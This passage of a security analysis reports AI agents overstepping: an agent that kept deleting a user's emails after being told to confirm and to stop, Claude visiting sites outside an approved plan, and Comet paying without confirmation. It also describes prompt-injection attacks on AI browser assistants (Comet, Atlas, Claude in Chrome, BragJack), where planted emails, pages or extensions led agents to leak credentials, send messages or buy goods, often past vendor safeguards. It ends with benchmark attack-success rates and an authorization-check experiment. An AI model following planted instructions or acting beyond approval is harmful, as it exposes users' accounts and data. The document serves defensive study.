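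A later attack bypassed a different outbound limit, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts the product to make data theft through prompt injection harder. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that crafted content could bypass these restrictions through a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview and send out data from the user's chats. The flaw had been patched by then. Outbound limits are still useful, since both attacks depended on particular gaps that the vendor could close, but customers can't assume that a setting covers every route out of a product.

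### Comet in 2025

The first widely known case in a browser involved Perplexity's Comet, which had access to the user's signed-in accounts. In August 2025, researchers at Brave found that Comet would follow instructions hidden in a public Reddit post when a user pointed it to the page, according to Futurism's *Agent Grift*. *What It Is, Not What It Says* cites reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

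Reddit exists to publish text by strangers, so it could hardly have prevented this by removing every sentence an assistant might treat as an instruction. The failure was in Comet, which let text on one site direct its actions on others. Brave wrote that such attacks make the same-origin policy "effectively useless". Brave makes a competing browser, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who do not make one, later reached a similar conclusion about several products.

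LayerX, a browser security company, reported another vulnerability in Comet before OpenAI released Atlas. According to TIME, Perplexity first told LayerX that it "could not identify any security impact". A spokesperson later told the magazine that the bug report had been poorly worded. That may be true, and a vendor can only assess what a report makes clear, but poor wording is a weak reason for leaving a flaw in place because the vendor, unlike users, can ask for a better explanation.

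### LayerX's puzzle page

In June 2026, LayerX published a test of five assistants in AI browsers and a sixth, Claude's Chrome extension. The user, who was signed in to GitHub, a service where programmers store code, asked each assistant to solve a puzzle on a web page that contained the attacker's instructions. All six assistants copied login credentials from a private GitHub repository and gave them to the attacker. The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared for the test.

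The vendors' responses, as LayerX recorded them, differed widely:

| Vendor | Product | Date of LayerX's report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
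| Anthropic | Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

These descriptions give only one side. Mascellino (2026) attributed them to LayerX in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and said the publication had contacted the vendors individually.

A vendor's fix may also protect against less than it seems to. The vendor can train a model to recognize one puzzle page, or add a filter for it, without making the model much better at resisting the next one. OpenAI fixed this problem in Atlas, but Zenity, another security company, misled the same browser in a different way.

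Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe approvals that mostly apply before an assistant sends, buys or deletes something. LayerX recommends asking the user earlier, before the assistant reads from a signed-in account, and argues that one question about copying data from GitHub would have stopped the theft. The user would have had a good chance of stopping it, since solving a puzzle doesn't obviously require access to a private repository. The same question would be less useful when the user has asked for an inbox summary, which requires reading private messages.

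### Zenity's attacks on five browsers

The widest set of demonstrations came from Zenity, which presented them at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Its researchers misled assistants in five products by planting instructions in ordinary content. Their most fully reported attacks concerned three of them:

| Product | Carrier | What the researchers reached | Vendor's response |
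|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Gmail messages, all files in Google Drive, and accounts with Slack, X and Claude | Closed the report without a fix |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment under a post on X | WhatsApp messages to every contact, and an Amazon order to the attacker's address | Acknowledged the risk without a patch |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Local files and everything in a 1Password password manager | Blocked file access, but Zenity got past the block twice |

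Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* also reported that Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and that Edge's assistant corrupted a database. Both browsers had restrictions meant to block access to programs on the user's computer, but the researchers quickly bypassed them.

The attack on Claude began when the user asked for a summary of recent emails. Claude still produced the summary, so the user had no obvious sign that anything else had happened. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that the attack worked even in the mode that asks before acting, because one of Claude's tools could run without the website approval that the mode otherwise required. In the attack on Google Drive, the user approved a plan that included Drive, but the planted email had influenced that plan, so the approval gave the user little protection.

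Claude also went beyond an approved plan when there was no attacker. An earlier threat analysis, also published as Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, describes a user who approved a plan to summarize a page. Claude then visited Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. The visit did no harm, but people who approve a list of websites reasonably expect the assistant to visit only those sites. Anthropic has since changed the side panel and its approval modes, so the current product may behave differently.

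Enterprise administrators can also limit the extension to approved domains, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. This would do little against the email attack at a company that uses Gmail and Drive for work, because both would be approved. A similar limit could have stopped the attacks on Atlas, which started from a post on X and ended in WhatsApp and Amazon.

In those attacks, the user had asked Atlas only to sign up for a newsletter mentioned on X. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened browser the researchers had tested. The researchers got past the defenses that relied on judgment, including the classifiers and an instruction to confirm before sending messages. They could not bypass a limit in Atlas's code that stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. Atlas instead asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the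 order, and Rufus did.

The code enforced its rule perfectly, but the rule applied to a button rather than to the purchase itself. OpenAI could not have listed every way to buy something on every website, so a narrow rule like this will usually miss some. A cruder rule that kept Atlas off Amazon during a newsletter signup would have been more effective.

Amazon was also involved, because its assistant, Rufus, accepted an order that the customer had not made. In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' rogue actions, but Rufus did not block this one. Rufus could not easily have detected this, since the request came from the customer's signed-in account, but Amazon could have required a separate confirmation for an order to a new address.

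### Instructions from other browser extensions

Other extensions in the same browser can sometimes give an assistant instructions directly, so an attacker doesn't always need to plant text in a web page or email. According to CyberScoop, LayerX discovered that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could give Claude in Chrome instructions this way. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed.

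Anthropic responded in May 2026 by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. In July, Manifold Security found that another extension could still start those tasks if it could run a script on Claude's website. The tasks read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw was still present in the current release, eight versions after the restriction.

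The vendor's code failed in both modes, but the user's settings made a large difference. In the default mode at the time, Claude asked the user to approve the forged task, so the user could refuse. In the mode that let it act without asking, it read the data silently. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that Manifold rated the flaw high severity in the default mode and critical in the other.

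In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security used a method called BragJack to extend this kind of attack to Chrome's Gemini Live, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (Trent, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, 2026). A single malicious extension, already installed, could supply the assistant's complete instructions. Together, the demonstrations reached local files, browsing history, screenshots, the camera and microphone, and the user's email, though only some of them reached files and sensors (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026).

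Loupia (2026) reports in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* that the extension needed only the permissions people usually give an ad blocker. Those permissions are broad, but a user wouldn't expect them to include control of an assistant that can open local files. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and the research earned more than $20,000 in bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws).

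The user could have prevented such an attack by refusing the extension, and an employer could have prevented it by restricting which extensions its staff may install. But in all five products, ordinary extensions were poorly separated from a much more powerful assistant, and only the companies that make the browsers and assistants can correct that.

### A bug to patch or a property of the design

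Anthropic handled two reports about its Chrome extension differently in January 2026. One concerned a flaw in a component from another company, Arkose Labs, that could have let attackers read private documents and send emails as the victim. BeyondMachines says the version that fixed it was released on 15 January. The other was Zenity's first report, dated 27 December, which described an email that misled Claude. Anthropic closed it on 27 January as "Informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but don't call for a fix. HackerOne, which handles such reports for vendors, had already closed Zenity's second report, which showed full account takeovers, as a duplicate. Anthropic said the second report was ineligible for its disclosure program.

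The possible harm was similar, but the faults were different. An engineer can replace a faulty component and check that the attack no longer works, but nobody can repair a model's tendency to follow planted text in the same way. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* quotes Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, as saying, "This is not a bug we can patch away". Some vendors Zenity contacted issued fixes, while others argued that the behavior was intended.

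Nolan (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI also considered some attacks on AI browsers likely to persist. In February 2026, OpenAI told Zenity that its findings on Atlas reflected "meaningful risks" and that it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. OpenAI did not issue a patch because, Zenity said, an agent's job is to read content and act on it.

The reported responses mostly follow this distinction:

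| Case | Main fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Arkose component in Claude's extension | Code | Patched |
| Lockdown Mode | Code | Patched |
| BragJack | Code | Google and Microsoft patched their browsers |
| Forged tasks in Claude's extension | Code | Partly fixed in May, still open in July |
| EchoLeak | Filters and code | Fixed |
| LayerX's puzzle page | The model's judgment | One fix, one failed patch and four without a fix |
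| Zenity's email to Claude | The model's judgment and an incomplete approval check | Closed as informative |
| Zenity's comment to Atlas | The model's judgment | Acknowledged, without a patch |

Researchers and vendors who call this behavior a property of the design can draw opposite conclusions from it. If the behavior is intended, a vendor can advise customers to limit what the assistant can access and treat the remaining risk as accepted. Zenity concludes that vendors should assume the assistant will be misled and restrict it with code.

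Zenity has the better argument about where to focus the work. Calling the entire attack a design property excuses flaws that vendors can fix. A vendor may be unable to stop a model from being misled, but it still chooses whether a misled model can share a whole Drive without a specific approval. Engineers could close the gap in Claude's approval check even if the model could still be misled. Microsoft could likewise fix the route used in EchoLeak without solving prompt injection in general.

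Vendors can reasonably object that an assistant unable to act on what it reads can't follow a link in an email or sign someone up for a newsletter. Every limit that would have stopped Zenity also stops some legitimate task, and users may move to a less restricted product. This is a good reason to leave some risk in place, but it doesn't justify leaving that risk undocumented. When a vendor closes a report as "informative", customers may get no patch notice and no date after which the product is safe. Administrators then depend on the researcher's publication to learn about a risk the vendor already knows about.

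The way vendors judge reports can also leave no one responsible for fixing a weakness. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it did not include a full prompt injection. Zenity supplied a complete attack, and OpenAI acknowledged the report but issued no patch. Neither report led OpenAI to change what Atlas could do after a successful prompt injection. OpenAI shut the browser down four days after Zenity's talk.

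### Attacks in use

Planted instructions also exist outside demonstrations. *What It Is, Not What It Says* cites two reports of injections on live websites aimed at agents. Such injections show that somebody is trying to influence assistants, but not that an assistant followed them or that anybody lost data. Whoever wrote them may have wanted something fairly harmless, such as a favorable summary.

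Zenity found clearer signs of criminal intent in a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to an agent. Attackers had copied legitimate skills and let the copies build up a clean record. They later added instructions to collect passwords and other credentials from programmers' computers. GitHub and Vercel, which runs the registry, removed the listings within hours of Zenity's disclosure.

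Well over a million installations of the affected family of skills may have been exposed, but Zenity gives no count of stolen credentials. The campaign also targeted software developers, whose agents often have access to more valuable credentials than an office worker's assistant. The registry's control failed first, since a user who checked a skill before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

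Microsoft found another campaign, in which malicious extensions imitated popular AI sidebar tools. Some agentic browsers downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval, which Microsoft attributes to their convincing names and descriptions. This makes BragJack more worrying, because that attack requires a malicious extension in the browser, and an assistant may install one that a careful user might refuse. Microsoft does not report that these extensions took control of an assistant the way BragJack did.

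### Why cases don't give a rate

A successful demonstration shows that a particular harm was possible in a particular version of a product, but not how often it happens. Researchers choose a target, revise the attack until it works and publish the result. Zenity spent days on Atlas's purchase button before finding another route. A criminal could be just as patient, so the result is still valid, but it doesn't show what typically happens when someone asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter.

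Counts of published incidents can mix researchers' demonstrations with harm to the public. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. It classified Zenity's research as an incident because, according to its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), the attack "directly led to unauthorized spamming of WhatsApp contacts". Those messages were part of a proof of concept.

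The true number could also be higher than the published one, so a lack of known victims is poor evidence that attacks are rare. The victim of an attack like the one on Claude gets the expected summary, and the websites receive requests from the customer's signed-in account. People who later find that somebody has used their accounts may blame a stolen password.

The number of cases is also a poor basis for comparing vendors. Claude in Chrome appears in many of them, which may reflect weaker defenses, but researchers also have more reason to study a popular product with broad access. The three small vendors in LayerX's test appear only once, but they never replied to its report.

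Most of the researchers behind these cases have a commercial interest in them. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and it announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk. LayerX sells browser security. Such companies gain from making the problem look widespread and the vendors' defenses look inadequate. It would be harder for them to fake a demonstration, because vendors and competitors can try to reproduce it and a false claim would damage their business.

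The commercial interest calls for more skepticism about the general claims than about the individual results. Patches and bounties give the results some independent support, since a vendor has little reason to pay for a flaw that doesn't exist. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's work supports the underlying point about the same-origin policy, but not every claim built on it. Vendors have the opposite interest, so the same skepticism applies when they describe a report as informative or a risk as intended.

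### Accidents without an attacker

The best-known accident happened to a safety director at Meta. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, she told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

No stranger had written anything to mislead the agent. It had permission to delete email, and her only protection was an instruction it was supposed to follow. The study concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. A connector without a delete function would have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored her. An approval request enforced by code might also have prevented it, like the one Anthropic says it requires before Claude permanently deletes messages.

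The usual division of responsibility is hard to apply here. Someone who sets up an open-source agent does much of the work that a vendor and an administrator would do for a finished product, including choosing its permissions, so this user was partly responsible for the agent's access to her inbox. But she had asked for the right thing, and the developers could have made confirmation a setting in code. Her mistake was to treat an instruction as a limit. She works on AI safety, so it is difficult to blame ignorance of AI, and office workers will make the same mistake.

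Other failures fall between an accident and an attack. *What It Is, Not What It Says* describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to an imitation of Walmart's online store to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet paid within seconds, using the user's saved address and card, without asking the user to confirm. The store was fraudulent, but Comet did what the user had asked. A human shopper might also have been fooled, though probably not so quickly. A detector for planted instructions could easily miss such a page, because the page needs only the instructions of an ordinary checkout.

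Perplexity could have required confirmation before any payment, which would have given the user a chance to check the web address. In the inbox case, the user noticed and objected, but the agent kept deleting. A stop command has to work outside the model, by ending the program or withdrawing its access, because a model that has ignored one instruction may ignore another.

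## Measured rates of successful prompt injection

AI companies estimate how often prompt injection succeeds by attacking their own models many times under controlled conditions. They publish most of the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two can differ widely for the same test. In a browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, 31.5% of attempts against an older model succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%).

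### How the tests work

In each scenario, testers give the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox, and place hostile text in something it will read during the task. They then check whether the attacker got the intended result, such as a private message leaving the account. In Anthropic's browser test, a program makes this check.

The result depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those attacks and still fail against new ones. It therefore tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In the coding test, however, Gray Swan trains Shade against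 earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new one, so its attacks are well adapted to the scenarios but not to the model being scored.

Testers also decide which safeguards to leave on. A test of the model alone shows how well its training works, while a test with safeguards is closer to what customers use. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, combines its injection detectors with the AI reviewer that checks each action.

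All these rates cover only cases in which the assistant encounters an attack. Anthropic selects browser scenarios in which the model always sees the hostile content. A rate of 3% therefore means that a skilled attack succeeds in 3% of encounters. The rate across ordinary tasks would be much lower, because most of them involve no attack.

### Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.6

In figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of prompt injection varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts. According to the news site VentureBeat, attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

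The 17.8% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but the two later figures are probably the shares of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. They equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios against a persistent attacker.

The single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk of any particular task. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.822ⁿ, which is 79% for eight attempts and almost 100% for 200. Shade-style attacks reached only about 79% after 200 attempts, so the scenarios must differ greatly in difficulty. The attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in about three. An employer can't take 17.8% as the risk for its own expense process, which may resemble either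 group.

Later models resisted attacks much better in computer use. In the July 2026 test, again with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts and in 7 of 14 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, all in one scenario. Small differences in such a test mean little. For example, turning on the detectors cut the success rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded rose from seven to eight.

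### Zero successes in the browser

The browser test is more relevant to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. In July, Anthropic ran its models in Cowork's harness on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. These results come from runs in which the models reasoned before acting:

| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
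| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was far easier to mislead than Sonnet 5, even though it is one of Anthropic's strongest models. Auto mode removed almost all of the difference, so in this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model.

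Many customers' setups fall between the two in the table. Cowork always runs the detectors, so nobody uses it without safeguards, but users can turn auto mode off. Anthropic's browser results don't include a rate for the detectors alone, which is the protection users have when they choose to skip approvals.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a strong conclusion from zero successful injections in 129 scenarios, a result that, according to the article, holds only with auto mode on. If the scenarios were independent and the true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 2.3% of scenarios, with 95% confidence.

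The number of scenarios is a safer basis for the bound than the number of attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures suggest. Treating all 1,290 of Anthropic's attempts as independent would lower the bound from 2.3% to about 0.2%. Even the 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Anthropic curated them, so they are not a random sample of what an assistant encounters on the web.

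The choice of attacks also limits the result. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in July, but explained in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 that testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. The zero is good evidence that auto mode stops strong existing attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps revising an attack against the current product.

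The September test had 110 scenarios. With auto mode on, attackers again had no success against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or the new Fable 5.1, and succeeded once in 1,100 attempts against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Models from different companies can be compared on an outside benchmark that grew out of a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

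Contestants tried to trick leading models into doing irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. For the version Anthropic used in July, Gray Swan kept 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use.

The main figure is the probability, averaged over scenarios, that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. It was 2.0% for Opus 5, and a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. Anthropic reported 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have included some.

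Repeated attempts also raised the success rate in Gray Swan's earlier tests. According to The Decoder, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% after 100.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results from a larger version of the benchmark with about 1,800 attacks. The table gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts:

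| Model | July version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

All three models with results in both columns did worse on the larger version, which suggests the added attacks were harder. An older benchmark score can therefore make a model look safer than a newer score would.

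The competition also distorts the ranking. Competitors tailor attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to score worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not included. Anthropic therefore excluded models that recent competitions had targeted, which makes the comparison fairer but removes some older models that customers may still use.

### Why Opus 5 has several different rates

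Anthropic's two system cards give noticeably different results for Opus 5. All the figures below come from tests with reasoning on and without safeguards specific to prompt injection:

| Test and unit | July | September | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | 37 scenarios instead of 28 |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% | An older model answered many requests |
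| Coding with a stronger attacker, share of attempts | | 90.93% | Longer and more varied training of Shade |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 0.54% | 0.18% | Few successes in either test |
| Browser, share of attempts | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 scenarios instead of 129 |

The coding figure probably rose from 0.56% to 2.68% because the September tests were the first to include a fallback to an older model. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for misuse of its models in cybersecurity and biology, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model may answer it instead. In these tests, Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to prompt injection, answered 57% of the coding requests sent to Opus 5.

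The effect was even larger for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of Fable 5.1's coding requests, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the fallback made no clear difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, so it probably doesn't explain Opus 5's higher figure there.

The model a customer chooses may not be the one that reads a hostile page. In the September browser test without safeguards, sessions with Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. An employer that approved Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection would have little reason to expect this fallback. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

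The 90.93% comes from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more diverse attacks. This version succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios. With the detectors on, its success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, and does not consider it representative of actual threats.

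That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But the earlier attacker had also trained on those scenarios and succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts. The model and the tasks were the same, so nearly all of the increase came from a better attacker. A low rate shows that a model withstood an attacker of a certain skill, and it can become outdated as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version as its main coding benchmark.

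Some of the July figures were also mislabeled. Gray Swan found that runs of newer Claude models marked "without thinking" had let the models reason first. In computer use without safeguards, the corrected rate for Opus 5 without reasoning was 3.57% of attempts, compared with 0.39% in July, although the new runs also included fallbacks. To their credit, the companies disclosed and corrected the error themselves, but a customer could not have discovered it from the July card.

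### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported average success rates for indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic cautions that they are not the probability of a real breach.

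OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect prompt injection attempts and Astra resisted 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Astra's improvement over Sol was closer to threefold, with the rate of successful injection within 15 attempts falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. One likely reason for the difference between the two tests is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test Astra, which may have made Astra especially good at resisting GPT-Red. The tests also use different scenarios, which could explain part of the gap. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help, OpenAI took half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no similar precaution for its internal prompt injection test.

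The two kinds of test rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. Luna was the hardest to mislead in OpenAI's test but the easiest on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

OpenAI also measured harm without planted instructions, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Under the default confirmation policy, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, and Sol in 8.0%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. A customer who looks only at prompt injection rates will miss this risk, which may be just as large.

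### Small rates and many exposures

A low rate per attempt can still produce frequent successes in a large organization. Suppose 1,000 employees' assistants each read one hostile email, and each email has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's July benchmark. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the expected number of successes is five. At 0.1%, the rate for Fable 5.1 on the larger version of the benchmark, the chance of at least one success is still 63%.

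This calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent, but they will tend to agree if an attacker sends the same message to 1,000 people who use the same model. Anthropic notes that one such email can compromise every agent that summarizes it. The calculation therefore overstates the chance of at least one success, because a message that fails once will probably fail again. It also understates the damage from a message that works, which could affect hundreds of accounts rather than five.

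Attackers can also send a malicious message to a million people at almost no cost, so a vendor has to plan for many more attacks than an employer does. For a single user who rarely visits a hostile page, the same 0.5% success rate may be a tolerable risk, especially if the assistant can't access anything valuable.

### Low rates and successful attacks

Near-zero attack success rates in tests are compatible with successful attacks by outside researchers. Anthropic measured how often a set of attacks worked across chosen scenarios, whereas Zenity and other researchers needed only one attack that worked. A model could resist 99.9% of the attacks in a benchmark and still fail every time against an attack outside it.

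The products and versions differed too. Zenity first reported its email attack on Claude in December 2025, seven months before Opus 5 came out, so the July results may reflect progress since then. But that attack also exploited a gap in Claude's approval check, and BragJack worked through a browser extension. A test that plants text in web pages can't detect faults like these.

Anthropic argues that its Shade tests are harsher than real attacks because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they try repeatedly. This is persuasive for a company's private agent with unusual tools, but less so for Claude in Chrome, because an attacker can subscribe, rehearse on a personal account and send the victim a single finished attack. Anthropic might notice the rehearsal on its own servers.

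People attacking the current product directly would provide better evidence. Earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked Anthropic's latest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so customers first saw the zero success rate without that check.

### Comparing companies

The tenfold difference between OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra and Anthropic's 2.09% for Opus 5 in the browser is meaningless because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI used its own automated attacker across several kinds of environment. Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in a browser and turned off safeguards that its product always has. Either company could change its figure substantially by changing the attacker, as the two versions of Shade show.

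The larger Gray Swan benchmark allows a better comparison because the attacks were nearly the same, 1,804 in Anthropic's report and 1,810 in OpenAI's. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against Astra. Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 lacked those specific to prompt injection, so this difference probably didn't favor Fable 5.1. The results are reasonable evidence that Fable 5.1 was more resistant to prompt injection in those scenarios in September, but weaker evidence about browsing, which the benchmark does not test separately.

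Even this comparison should be read with care. Anthropic put the strongest rival model at 9.2%, which is worse than the 8.5% OpenAI reported for Astra, so its ranking apparently left Astra out. Each company also chooses which results to publish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model on 9 November, so an administrator relying on the September figures should check whether they still describe the model in use. The newer model's system card has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

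A model's rate also can't substitute for the rate of a product that contains it. The 9.2% rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash is weak evidence of the rate for Gemini in Chrome, which adds its own safeguards. Anthropic's zero rate with auto mode doesn't carry over to Copilot Cowork, which has Microsoft's harness and filters. To know how often Copilot Cowork fails, its customers would need a test of Microsoft's whole system, with the connectors and permissions they use.

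## Experiments with checks outside the model

The rates in system cards measure how well a model and its safeguards resist an attack. Other researchers assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and try to limit the consequences. In their designs, the model can propose any action, but ordinary code decides whether it goes ahead. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and argue that this decision should be made when the agent calls a tool. They argue that the check should require more than a valid credential and also establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits.

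Code can enforce a limit reliably, but someone has to set it. The experiments differ mostly in who sets the limit and how much useful work the limit prevents.

### The authority envelope

Hossen tested a check on two actions that give an outsider lasting access to an account. One is approving another application's request on a consent screen. The other is registering a webhook, an address to which a service sends notices, in this case about billing events.

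Hossen identifies each action by an authority tuple, a short list of values that determine who gets access to what. For a consent screen, the tuple is (client, account, scope), where the client is the application asking for access. For a webhook, it is only the address. The authority envelope of a task is the set of tuples that the user's request authorizes. The service carries out a requested action only if its tuple is in the task's envelope.

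If a user asks the assistant to approve access for an application called Billing Export Helper to an account called Billing Workspace, the envelope holds one tuple: that client, that account and the scope of the pending request. If the user asks only for a summary of a page, the request includes no client, account or scope, so the envelope is empty and the service refuses every approval during that task, even if a page presents the approval as a necessary step.

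A vaguer task, such as completing whatever setup work a guide lists, also gets an empty envelope. Registering a webhook could be part of the work the user delegated, but the user has not chosen where the billing events should go.

### Results with and without the check

Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 on a local server with synthetic websites and accounts. The agents used an open-source browser framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. The attacker controlled only a short note on one page that the agent had to read. The server recorded whether an approval or registration went through.

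| Condition | Unauthorized actions completed |
|---|---|
| Planted note, no defense | 73 of 73 runs |
| Planted note, written instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 (consent screen only) | 7 of 10 runs |
| Planted note, check at the service | 0 of 70 runs |
| Harmless page, same tasks | 0 of 92 runs |

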